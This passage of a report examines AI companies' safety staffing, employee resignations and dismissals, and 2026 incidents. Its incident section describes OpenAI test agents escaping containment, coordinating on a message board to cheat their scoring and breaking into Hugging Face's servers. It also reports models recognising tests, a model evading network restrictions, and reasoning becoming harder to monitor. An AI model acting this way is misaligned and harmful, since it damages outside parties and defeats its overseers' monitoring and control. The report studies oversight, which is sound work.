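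### Job advertisements

Companies keep their staff lists private but publish their vacancies. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study from the research group Epoch AI, examined open jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in early March 2026.

| Share of open jobs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
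| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Sales had become the largest category of job openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Jobs helping customers use AI grew especially fast, from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI.

Epoch's study has no figure for safety jobs, but its other figures show how difficult it would be for OpenAI to keep safety at 4.4% of staff. OpenAI had 21 openings for designing its own chips, about 3% of the total, so it was advertising roughly 700 jobs. About 31 of its next 700 hires would have to work on safety. Only about 49 of the openings were in research, and these included jobs making models more capable, so research could supply all 31 only if nearly two-thirds of its new staff worked on safety. OpenAI could hire some of the 31 in policy, engineering or investigations, which Epoch may have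 put in different categories.

Job listings are also a poor measure of how many people a company employs. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a company might make one hire from a listing, or ten, or none. Twenty openings on a team could mean that the team is growing, that it does not exist yet, or that 20 people have just left. A company that lost half its safety staff and tried to replace them would appear, from its careers page, to be investing heavily in safety.

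The study is better evidence of where companies want to grow. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to sell more AI, and OpenAI had 15 openings just for a consumer device. That would be consistent with safety staff making up a shrinking share of employees, but it is weak evidence of how many safety staff there are.

### Research papers

Publications offer a longer record than staff counts. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) samples 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 posts from Anthropic's blog and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, but the DeepMind index starts in 2023.

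Finke used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no, so a title with a 60% chance of being about safety counted fully and one with a 40% chance did not count. Finke then used a statistical model to estimate how each company's share of safety publications had changed over time.

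The share rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. It fell at Anthropic, a trend Finke called "very robust". These results are almost the reverse of what the companies' reputations and staffing records would suggest, since OpenAI had been closing safety teams for the previous two years.

The fall in Anthropic's safety share may come largely from Finke's choice of sources. A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its alignment work on a separate website, which the analysis left out. The reader used Claude to compile an incomplete list of 15 examples, equal to about a sixth of the whole Anthropic sample. If Anthropic moved more of its safety work to that site over time, its measured safety share would fall even if its researchers did as much safety work as before. Finke agreed to include the site in a later version.

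The OpenAI sample is also small. Fifty-nine posts over ten years is about six a year, so reclassifying a single title would change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. Finke acknowledged that the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did, and that a single blog post might cover a minor result or several years' work.

A more basic problem is that companies tend to publish safety research and keep their best methods for building stronger models secret. If a company has 20 safety projects and 80 projects on making its models more capable, and publishes ten of each, safety makes up half of its publications but only a fifth of its research. If it then publishes only five of the capability projects, the safety share of its publications rises to two-thirds without any additional safety work. Greater secrecy could explain part of OpenAI's apparent improvement.

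DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its chatbots. This lowers the share of its publications that are about safety, even if its work on frontier models includes as much safety research as its rivals' does.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts safety papers at machine-learning conferences. DeepMind staff helped write 107 of them, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51. When the analysis assigned each paper to one main organisation, DeepMind's total fell to 42, because company researchers often work on projects that outsiders lead. The count also omits the blog posts and reports in which companies publish much of their safety work. Still, a company whose staff helped write 107 safety papers probably had more than 20 people working on safety, which is another reason to doubt the low figure that Olson's total seems to imply for DeepMind.

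A large number of papers can also hide gaps in what they cover. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, identified three topics on which companies had published little or nothing and had little incentive to do more:

- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous flaw in order to study it
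- multi-agent safety, the risks that arise when several AI systems interact
- safety by design, which means building systems to be safe from the start

The forecast was too pessimistic about at least the first, since Anthropic has published work on model organisms.

Old papers can also make a company look more active than it is. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that Google and Microsoft were among the largest publishers of AI safety papers, but much of the work dated from before ChatGPT. Microsoft eliminated its Ethics and Society team in 2023, which would not have lowered a count of its past papers.

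### One employee, four answers

These counts differ in large part because some people do safety work without belonging to a safety team. Suppose an engineer on a chatbot's product team spends two days of a five-day week training the chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons, and writes no papers. The engineer would add zero to a count of safety staff by job title, 0.4 to a count of full-time equivalents, one to a count of everyone who works on safety, and zero to a count of publications.

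In Microsoft's 2023 figures, the total number of people working on responsible AI was almost three times the number who did so full time. A critic and a defender of the company could therefore cite different numbers and both be accurate.

A count by job title may fall when a researcher joins a product team but keeps doing the same work, and the mergers at OpenAI, Google and Meta have made such cases more common. Anthropic's transfers could make the count too high, because they add engineers to the total before those engineers have learned their new jobs.

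### What companies would have to disclose

Companies would have to publish yearly totals back to at least 2020, using one definition of safety staff throughout, to show whether the number has fallen. They would need separate totals for ethics, alignment, testing for dangerous capabilities, preventing misuse, and policy, because otherwise a company could replace its ethicists with people who block spam and report no change. They would also need to give headcount and full-time equivalents for each category, and the company's total staff.

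Companies would also have to show how many people joined, left or changed jobs, and what reassigned staff were doing a year later. An outside auditor could compare the figures with payroll records and interview a sample of staff about how they spend their time. The auditor would also need to ask about reporting lines, because staff counts do not measure how much authority the staff have.

Some of this would be easy to produce. OpenAI already measures its researchers' working time to compare it with that of its AI agents, so it could start by dividing those hours between safety and other work.

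## Testimony from current and former employees

Employees can describe whether managers listen to ethics and safety staff, which a staff count can't show. Since 2024, a fair number of current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have spoken publicly about how their companies handle danger. Most of those who gave their names had already left. Their accounts are good evidence that many people close to the work, including many outside the safety teams, think the companies are moving too fast. They are weaker evidence that managers overruled safety staff about a particular model, because hardly anyone describes such a case.

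The people who left had different complaints, and some did not choose to go, but news coverage tends to group their exits together. For example, Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (February 2026) counted at least four senior people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week, and attributed the exits to "ethical concerns".

| Person | Employer and work | Exit | Main complaint or dispute |
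|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, alignment | Resigned, May 2024 | Safety came second to products |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, AGI readiness | Resigned, October 2024 | Limits on publishing |
| Ryan Beiermeister | OpenAI, product policy | Dismissed, January 2026 | Disputed; she had opposed erotic content in ChatGPT |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, safeguards research | Resigned, February 2026 | Pressure to set values aside |
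| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, research | Resigned, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, safety research | Left by October 2026 | Google's agreement with the Pentagon |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, model training | Resigned, September 2026 | A race to superintelligence |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni | OpenAI, safety and alignment | Dismissed, by 1 October 2026 | Disputed; OpenAI says they mishandled information |
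| David Robinson | OpenAI, safety transparency | Resigned, October 2026 | Releasing models first and repairing them later |

### The complaints of 2024

When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". At least part of his complaint could be checked, and later reporting on the computing power that Superalignment never received supports him. In response, Altman and Brockman defended their emphasis on testing models under development. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, which gave him a stake in a rival, but he had made the complaint before then.

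Brundage's criticism was much milder. He wanted more independence and thought OpenAI's limits on what he could publish were too tight, though he considered some limits reasonable. OpenAI offered to support his later work. In his farewell message, he encouraged colleagues to speak up and said people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising a concern.

Brundage became more critical in March 2025, after OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment*. According to Fortune (2025), he accused the company of rewriting its history and of favouring a model's release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His complaint was about the burden of proof. Under the rule he feared, a tester's estimate that a model had a one in five chance of helping someone build a weapon would not stop a launch, though it would if the developers had to show that the model was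 safe.

### Values, advertising and a military contract

Sharma announced his resignation from Anthropic in a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril" from a set of connected crises, including AI. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and within the company, how hard it was to let values govern actions. But he named no model, decision or manager, so outsiders can't check the criticism, and the letter hardly counts as evidence that Anthropic had weakened its safeguards. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been its head of safety.

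Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI the same week, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she worried that people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious doubts because they believed it had nothing to sell them. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and said the first advertisements would probably follow OpenAI's rules. But she argued that a company that depends on advertising has a growing incentive to loosen its rules, as Facebook had loosened its early privacy promises.

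OpenAI had promised that it would label advertisements clearly, that they would not affect ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see people's conversations. These promises concern the product as it was in early 2026. Hitzig's forecast was about later versions, so OpenAI could keep every promise for a year without proving her wrong. Her complaint is about ethics and money rather than catastrophe. It fits the earlier record at Microsoft and Meta, where commercial pressure changed ethics work without anyone needing to mention AGI.

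Beiermeister's case is harder to interpret. That February, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed her in January as vice-president of product policy. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic material, and had doubted that OpenAI could keep it away from children. OpenAI told her she was dismissed for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure was not related to any issue she had raised. Public evidence does not establish who is right about the motive. The case does show that a senior policy executive objected to a product while the company was planning it, as her job required.

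Turner's complaint concerned Google's agreement with a customer, the Pentagon. He said he made a proposal about the agreement and never got an answer. His account is little evidence of how well Google tests its models, but an adviser has very little authority if managers can ignore him without giving a reason. He also can't tell whether they rejected his proposal or never read it. Google has not given its side in detail. A spokesperson declined to comment before Turner testified in New York that October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

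### An Anthropic researcher's warning

The most widely read resignation came from Coxon, who did not work on safety. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pre-training, the first long stage of training, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). On 8 September 2026 he posted on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that more than 100 million people saw the posts overnight and that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. Neither company responded immediately, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

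Coxon gave a more careful account the next day. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but was worried about what would happen next. He said that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in oversight, and that fear of OpenAI and of China, which he sometimes found excessive, helped people justify pushing ahead. He also said that models detecting when they are being tested was now a daily part of the work.

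These remarks are more useful than the posts because in them Coxon separates what he saw from what he expects. He saw models recognise tests, which matters for oversight because if a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched, testers can learn little from a good result about how it will behave after release. His account supports the view that competition puts pressure on oversight, but he did not see Anthropic skip a safety step, so it does not show that the company has given in to that pressure.

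On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, along with Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had estimated the losses among its safety staff in 2024. Coxon said the companies' habit of moving fast and fixing things later was fine for a photo-sharing app but not for the most powerful technology ever built. He thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control", according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026).

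Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team. He surely knows more than Coxon about how Anthropic tests its models, but he was there to represent the company. OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy executives. Izaguirre reported that Graham and the executives said their systems were already improving people's lives and that they were highly focused on safety. Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that SpaceX's AI business had responded to a subpoena but was not expected to send anyone.

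*‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that none of the four companies could put a number on the worst-case risk. Coxon's "more likely than not" doesn't rest on a published calculation either, so the lack of a number isn't necessarily evasive. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI employee who became chief scientist of Britain's AI Safety Institute, has put the chance of extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%. Such estimates show what well-informed people fear, but they are less useful for judging how a company treats its safety staff than former employees' accounts of what happened inside it.

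### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni around the end of September 2026. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October. OpenAI said then that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depended on (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later, they published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

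Two of them had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and on an agreement between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Wang helped run the programme that sets out the case for a model being safe. The three describe separate events:

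- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni was in touch with people outside the company about the agreement on readable reasoning. He says he checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents and discussed the work with board members and senior executives.
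- Wang says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny leaking to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that a technique behind OpenAI's model Astra might make it harder to monitor. They argue that they had no motive, since the article hurt their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They write that rumours about a shared board-level memo were also circulating, but that OpenAI had never raised the matter with them.

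OpenAI replied on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific violations or link them to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported that the three fired employees believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety, which the company disputes.

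The two sides disagree mainly about whether the rules allowed information to be shared with outsiders. The three don't deny having extensive contact with outsiders. They say they followed the norms of the time, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they were doing the work. OpenAI says those policies were clear. The policies' dates and wording would do much to settle the dispute, as would evidence of whether OpenAI tolerated similar conduct by other staff. METR presumably still has Korbak's messages, though it may have to keep them confidential.

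OpenAI may also have been right about one of the three and wrong about another. Opening a message because of a leftover email setting is quite different from sending unreleased technical details to a rival company. OpenAI made one general statement about all three, so the public could not tell which kind of conduct it meant. Joshua Achiam, who had led its Mission Alignment team and left in July, wrote that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the kind of information OpenAI accuses them of mishandling matters a great deal.

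OpenAI had an earlier dispute of this kind in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. He later said he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers for comment, which he considered normal practice. He also said he had previously annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. The two disputes suggest that OpenAI's safety staff have had trouble working out what they may discuss with outside researchers. They don't prove that the company uses its confidentiality rules against critics, since any company with valuable secrets will dismiss people for leaking.

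### What the three researchers asked for

The letter's first request is that OpenAI keep its promise to place independent safety auditors inside the company. Altman had said on 12 September that evaluators would get ongoing access like that of employees. The three fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access.

Their second request is that OpenAI and other frontier companies stop developments that make models harder to monitor, for as long as safety depends on monitoring. Many models work through a problem in written steps, known as the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can read those steps for signs of trouble. For example, a model that is about to fake a test result may write down that it plans to do so. But if a new design lets the model do more of its reasoning in numbers that nobody can read, developers see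 only the finished answer.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, largely agrees with the letter about the problem. It quotes him as calling this kind of monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Korbak had investigated why it had become less effective in Astra-class models. This is probably the letter's most valuable technical evidence, because it comes from someone who studied the problem directly and does not depend on who was right about the dismissals.

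They also want OpenAI to reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to put in writing how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI could agree without conceding anything about the dismissals, and if its policies are as clear as it says, it would only have to publish them.

Staff may become more cautious whatever OpenAI's motive for the dismissals. For example, a tester who finds that a new model has started hiding part of its reasoning might want to ask a METR researcher whether other companies' models do the same. In August she would probably have sent a message, but in October, knowing that OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact and has not said publicly what he did wrong, she might ask the legal department first or not ask anyone. OpenAI would then get less value from its outside auditors, even if it had good grounds for all three dismissals.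 Brundage's advice that people overestimate the consequences of speaking up would have been much harder to give in October.

### Robinson's case against releasing and repairing

Robinson's resignation became public on 3 October in an essay for The Atlantic. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the current version of the Preparedness Framework. So he knew OpenAI's safety procedures about as well as anyone, although he was criticising a system he had helped build.

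Brundage was criticising "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, finding out what goes wrong and fixing it. OpenAI explained its reasoning in the 2025 post he criticised, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, in which case developers could only practise for that moment and treat weak systems with great caution. It now thinks AGI will be one point in a series of gradually more useful systems, in which case the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the present one.

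Robinson replied that this method guarantees periodic failures, which get bigger as the models get more capable. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that he cited the Hugging Face breach and a later failure in which a model got around its network restrictions and a monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down, as it was designed to. He then quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board and who considers a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control a real risk in the very near future. Robinson argued that if Christiano is right, the time for trial and error is over, because the worst mistake may be impossible to repair.

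If each launch has an independent 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure in 12 launches is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. With enough launches, a failure becomes almost certain.

OpenAI could answer that the 5% doesn't stay fixed, because its method is meant to help the company learn from each failure. But learning has to keep up with the growth in possible damage. If each generation of models is half as likely to fail as the last but can do three times as much harm, the expected harm still rises by half with each generation. Robinson's argument therefore holds even if AI develops gradually, as OpenAI expects, provided that the possible damage grows faster than the company learns or that some failures are irreversible.

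He wants AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with several layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He says he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of safety in aviation, nuclear power or the financial system, a claim the company could easily correct if it is wrong. He also wants a new science of alignment before anyone builds much stronger models, because researchers don't yet have a complete definition of alignment.

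The comparison with aviation and nuclear power has weaknesses. Both industries became careful partly by investigating accidents, so they are also examples of learning from failure. Their engineers understood well how a wing or a reactor behaves, whereas nobody can predict a new model's behaviour from its design. Backup systems help less when the same unexpected behaviour could defeat all of them. Robinson's call for new science partly meets this objection, but it also means that borrowing procedures from other industries would not be enough.

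OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of these measures are repairs made after something went wrong, which is the pattern Robinson objects to. The last promise addresses his argument, and OpenAI had some evidence for it. That week it had shelved a planned Astra release after the model failed its safety tests.

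Robinson blames the pace of work at OpenAI rather than a missing rule or bad people. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but wrote that the sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. In a later interview for *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026), he called the company's culture "broken". If he is right, hiring more safety staff would not solve the problem unless they also got more time.

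### Employees who stayed

The strongest evidence that concern extends beyond disgruntled former employees is a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that 394 OpenAI employees signed it, and that Wang coined "pacing," the term it popularized. Pacing means matching the speed of AI development to the progress of safety work.

The signatories would have been nearly 9% of OpenAI's workforce in March 2026, or 5% of the 8,000 employees it planned to have by the end of the year. Even if all of the company's roughly 200 safety staff had signed, about half the signatures would have come from people in other jobs.

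However, a reporter's notes quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2* say that Altman called the petition "very important", and suggest that OpenAI helped word it. Signing something the chief executive has praised takes less courage than contradicting him, and some people may have signed because they thought it was company policy. The petition shows that concern about speed was common and respectable at OpenAI, but not how many of the 394 signers would have supported a pause that OpenAI's leaders opposed.

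Stronger doubts emerged on 24 November 2026, almost eight weeks after news of the three dismissals, when Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only.

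OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither answer is a denial. Anthropic's point about internal models is a good one, because both companies' models had already broken out of test environments. Six days after its answer, Anthropic announced the delay to its next long training run.

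"Many employees" could mean 30 people or 1,000, and readers can't tell how many of them work with the models in question. Still, these employees know the newest systems, which Leike, Brundage and even Coxon do not. Many of them probably also own shares, so they would lose money if their company couldn't sell its best product. For these reasons, the report is better evidence than another resignation letter, even though the employees are unnamed.

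### Money, secrecy and who speaks

Readers of Robinson's essay quickly asked about his shares. Commenters quoted by 爱范儿 wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. Others suspected the warnings were marketing for OpenAI's future share sale, because calling a technology frightening makes it sound powerful. One defender replied that only people with money can afford to speak out, and that having money doesn't make what they say false.

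This suspicion is hardest to apply to Coxon. Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and he left after four. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns a stake in OpenAI, but he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, so it seems unlikely that he meant the warning to raise the value of that stake. Mills contrasts him with researchers at Google and elsewhere who resigned after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested.

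Former employees have also kept quiet for financial reasons. From at least 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned, which for many were most of their pay. The practice became public after Kokotajlo refused to sign, and OpenAI then dropped the terms. The silence of people who left before then is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied.

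Ordinary confidentiality duties still apply, which may explain why so much of the testimony is vague. A former tester can say that the culture is careless but may not be free to say which test the company skipped, on which model, and who approved it. Speakers could often be sued for disclosing the details that would let outsiders check their complaints.

The Straits Times reported that a bill before the New York City Council would give whistleblowers a share of any fines resulting from their reports. The bill would reward evidence of a violation rather than general warnings, which should encourage people to bring documents. But it would do little for someone like Robinson, because releasing a model and then finding and fixing a fault is usually legal.

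Self-selection is harder to correct. If a tenth of a company's 4,500 employees leave in a year, that is 450 people, of whom a handful write essays. Those who left for a better job, or who thought the company was careful enough, have little reason to publish anything, and neither do those who were alarmed but wanted another job in the industry. An outside organisation could reach these people too by running an anonymous survey of all safety staff, with the company's permission. It could ask them whether a manager had ever overruled their objection to a release, and what happened next.

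## Incidents, release decisions and outside assessments

If the loss of teams and leaders has weakened oversight, the effects should show in what companies overlook and release. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI missed weeks of warnings before its models attacked another company, but it then slowed work on its most advanced model. OpenAI's reorganisation of its safety staff in July can't explain why it missed the early warnings, which began well before then.

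### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it should never have happened.

OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. It gave them a difficult set of 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Agents that got stuck began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software. They also used the store to reach the internet.

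*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that 1,200 agents used the main message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the messages were about ways to cheat. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers, but expected the scoring system to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the scoring system had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

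The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | OpenAI closes Mission Alignment and hires a head of preparedness |
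| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note asking other agents for help |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time, a team at OpenAI notices an agent doing so |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken over the software store, repair it and resume testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
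| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects the activity, connects it to Hugging Face and tells the public |
| During July | OpenAI merges safety with research |
| End of July | OpenAI divides the Preparedness work by subject |

OpenAI detected related activity eight days after the break-in began, and a day later found evidence that its own agents were involved. Hugging Face noticed the break-in sooner. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and blamed an AI agent system, but did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

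The earlier delays are more worrying. More than six weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's technical report shows that the staff who responded to the alert of 27 June traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, but still advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not realise how important the message board was. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs.

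OpenAI led the investigation, and the security company CrowdStrike helped check the main findings. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, the outside evaluator, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, so their report explains little about why staff let the test continue in June.

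The most important change since then is that OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or testing. Before the breach, OpenAI ran automated monitors of models' reasoning on many training runs and on most of the coding agents its staff used, but not on the tests that led to the breach. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI, estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use.

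OpenAI also changed its rule for stopping work. After the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, at least for these alerts. Miles Brundage had complained in 2025 that OpenAI demanded too much proof of danger before it would hold back.

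### The breach and the reorganisations

Neither of the July reorganisations can have caused the failures of May and June. Preparedness still had its own head when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI divided the team's work only after disclosing the breach. The company denies that this amounted to disbanding the team. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the change as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody has reported any harm from it.

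The earlier closures could have contributed, but the link is speculative. Superalignment worked on a problem close to what went wrong, supervising systems that people can't easily check. With its promised computing power, the team might have given OpenAI better monitors by 2026, but the existing ones were good enough to catch the agents, and nobody had applied them to these tests. The roughly ten months without a head of preparedness are more likely to have had an effect. A senior person responsible only for catastrophic risk might have asked which tests had no monitoring, though no public evidence shows that this would have happened.

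The breach offers some support for OpenAI's argument that safety staff should work more closely with researchers. People in one part of the company had seen the message board in May, but leaders in another part did not understand it in July. Closer integration might have helped the warning reach them. It would have been less useful on 27 June, when the staff handling the alert knew about the message board and judged that the test could go on. OpenAI has not said whether those staff felt they had the authority to stop an important test.

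Anthropic's record is also a reason for caution. The company had been adding security and safety staff, yet in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* it described three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company's test environment had mistakenly given the models internet access. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in its own tests of an Anthropic model. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company made a similar mistake.

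These incidents seem to have been smaller than OpenAI's, and they did not involve weeks of missed warnings, as OpenAI's did. Still, companies with different staffing records all had models break into real systems within a few months. Better hacking ability and badly sealed test environments probably explain more of this than differences in staffing do.

### Rushed tests in 2024 and 2025

A few years ago, critics usually complained that companies tested their models too briefly before release. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

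In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to do testing that had once taken months. Testers had about six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. Automation saves time, but it works best for dangers that someone has already thought of.

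GPT-4o came out in the same week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. The rushed testing came before the company closed its Superalignment team, so the closure can't have caused it. Both may have come from the same hurry to release products.

By 2026, longer testing before release was no longer enough. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face, during a safety test. A company now has to protect outsiders from its tests as well, so its safety staff have work to do months before a launch, and even when no launch is planned.

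### OpenAI slows Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. One way to reach that level is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

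On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the breach, and said that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI may have been the first leading company to commit to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

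This is the best evidence that OpenAI's internal oversight still worked after the July changes. Test results changed the company's plans within a day, and the restrictions delayed research that OpenAI considers very important. But the restrictions were limited. Much of the computing power went to other models, and OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had indeed reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

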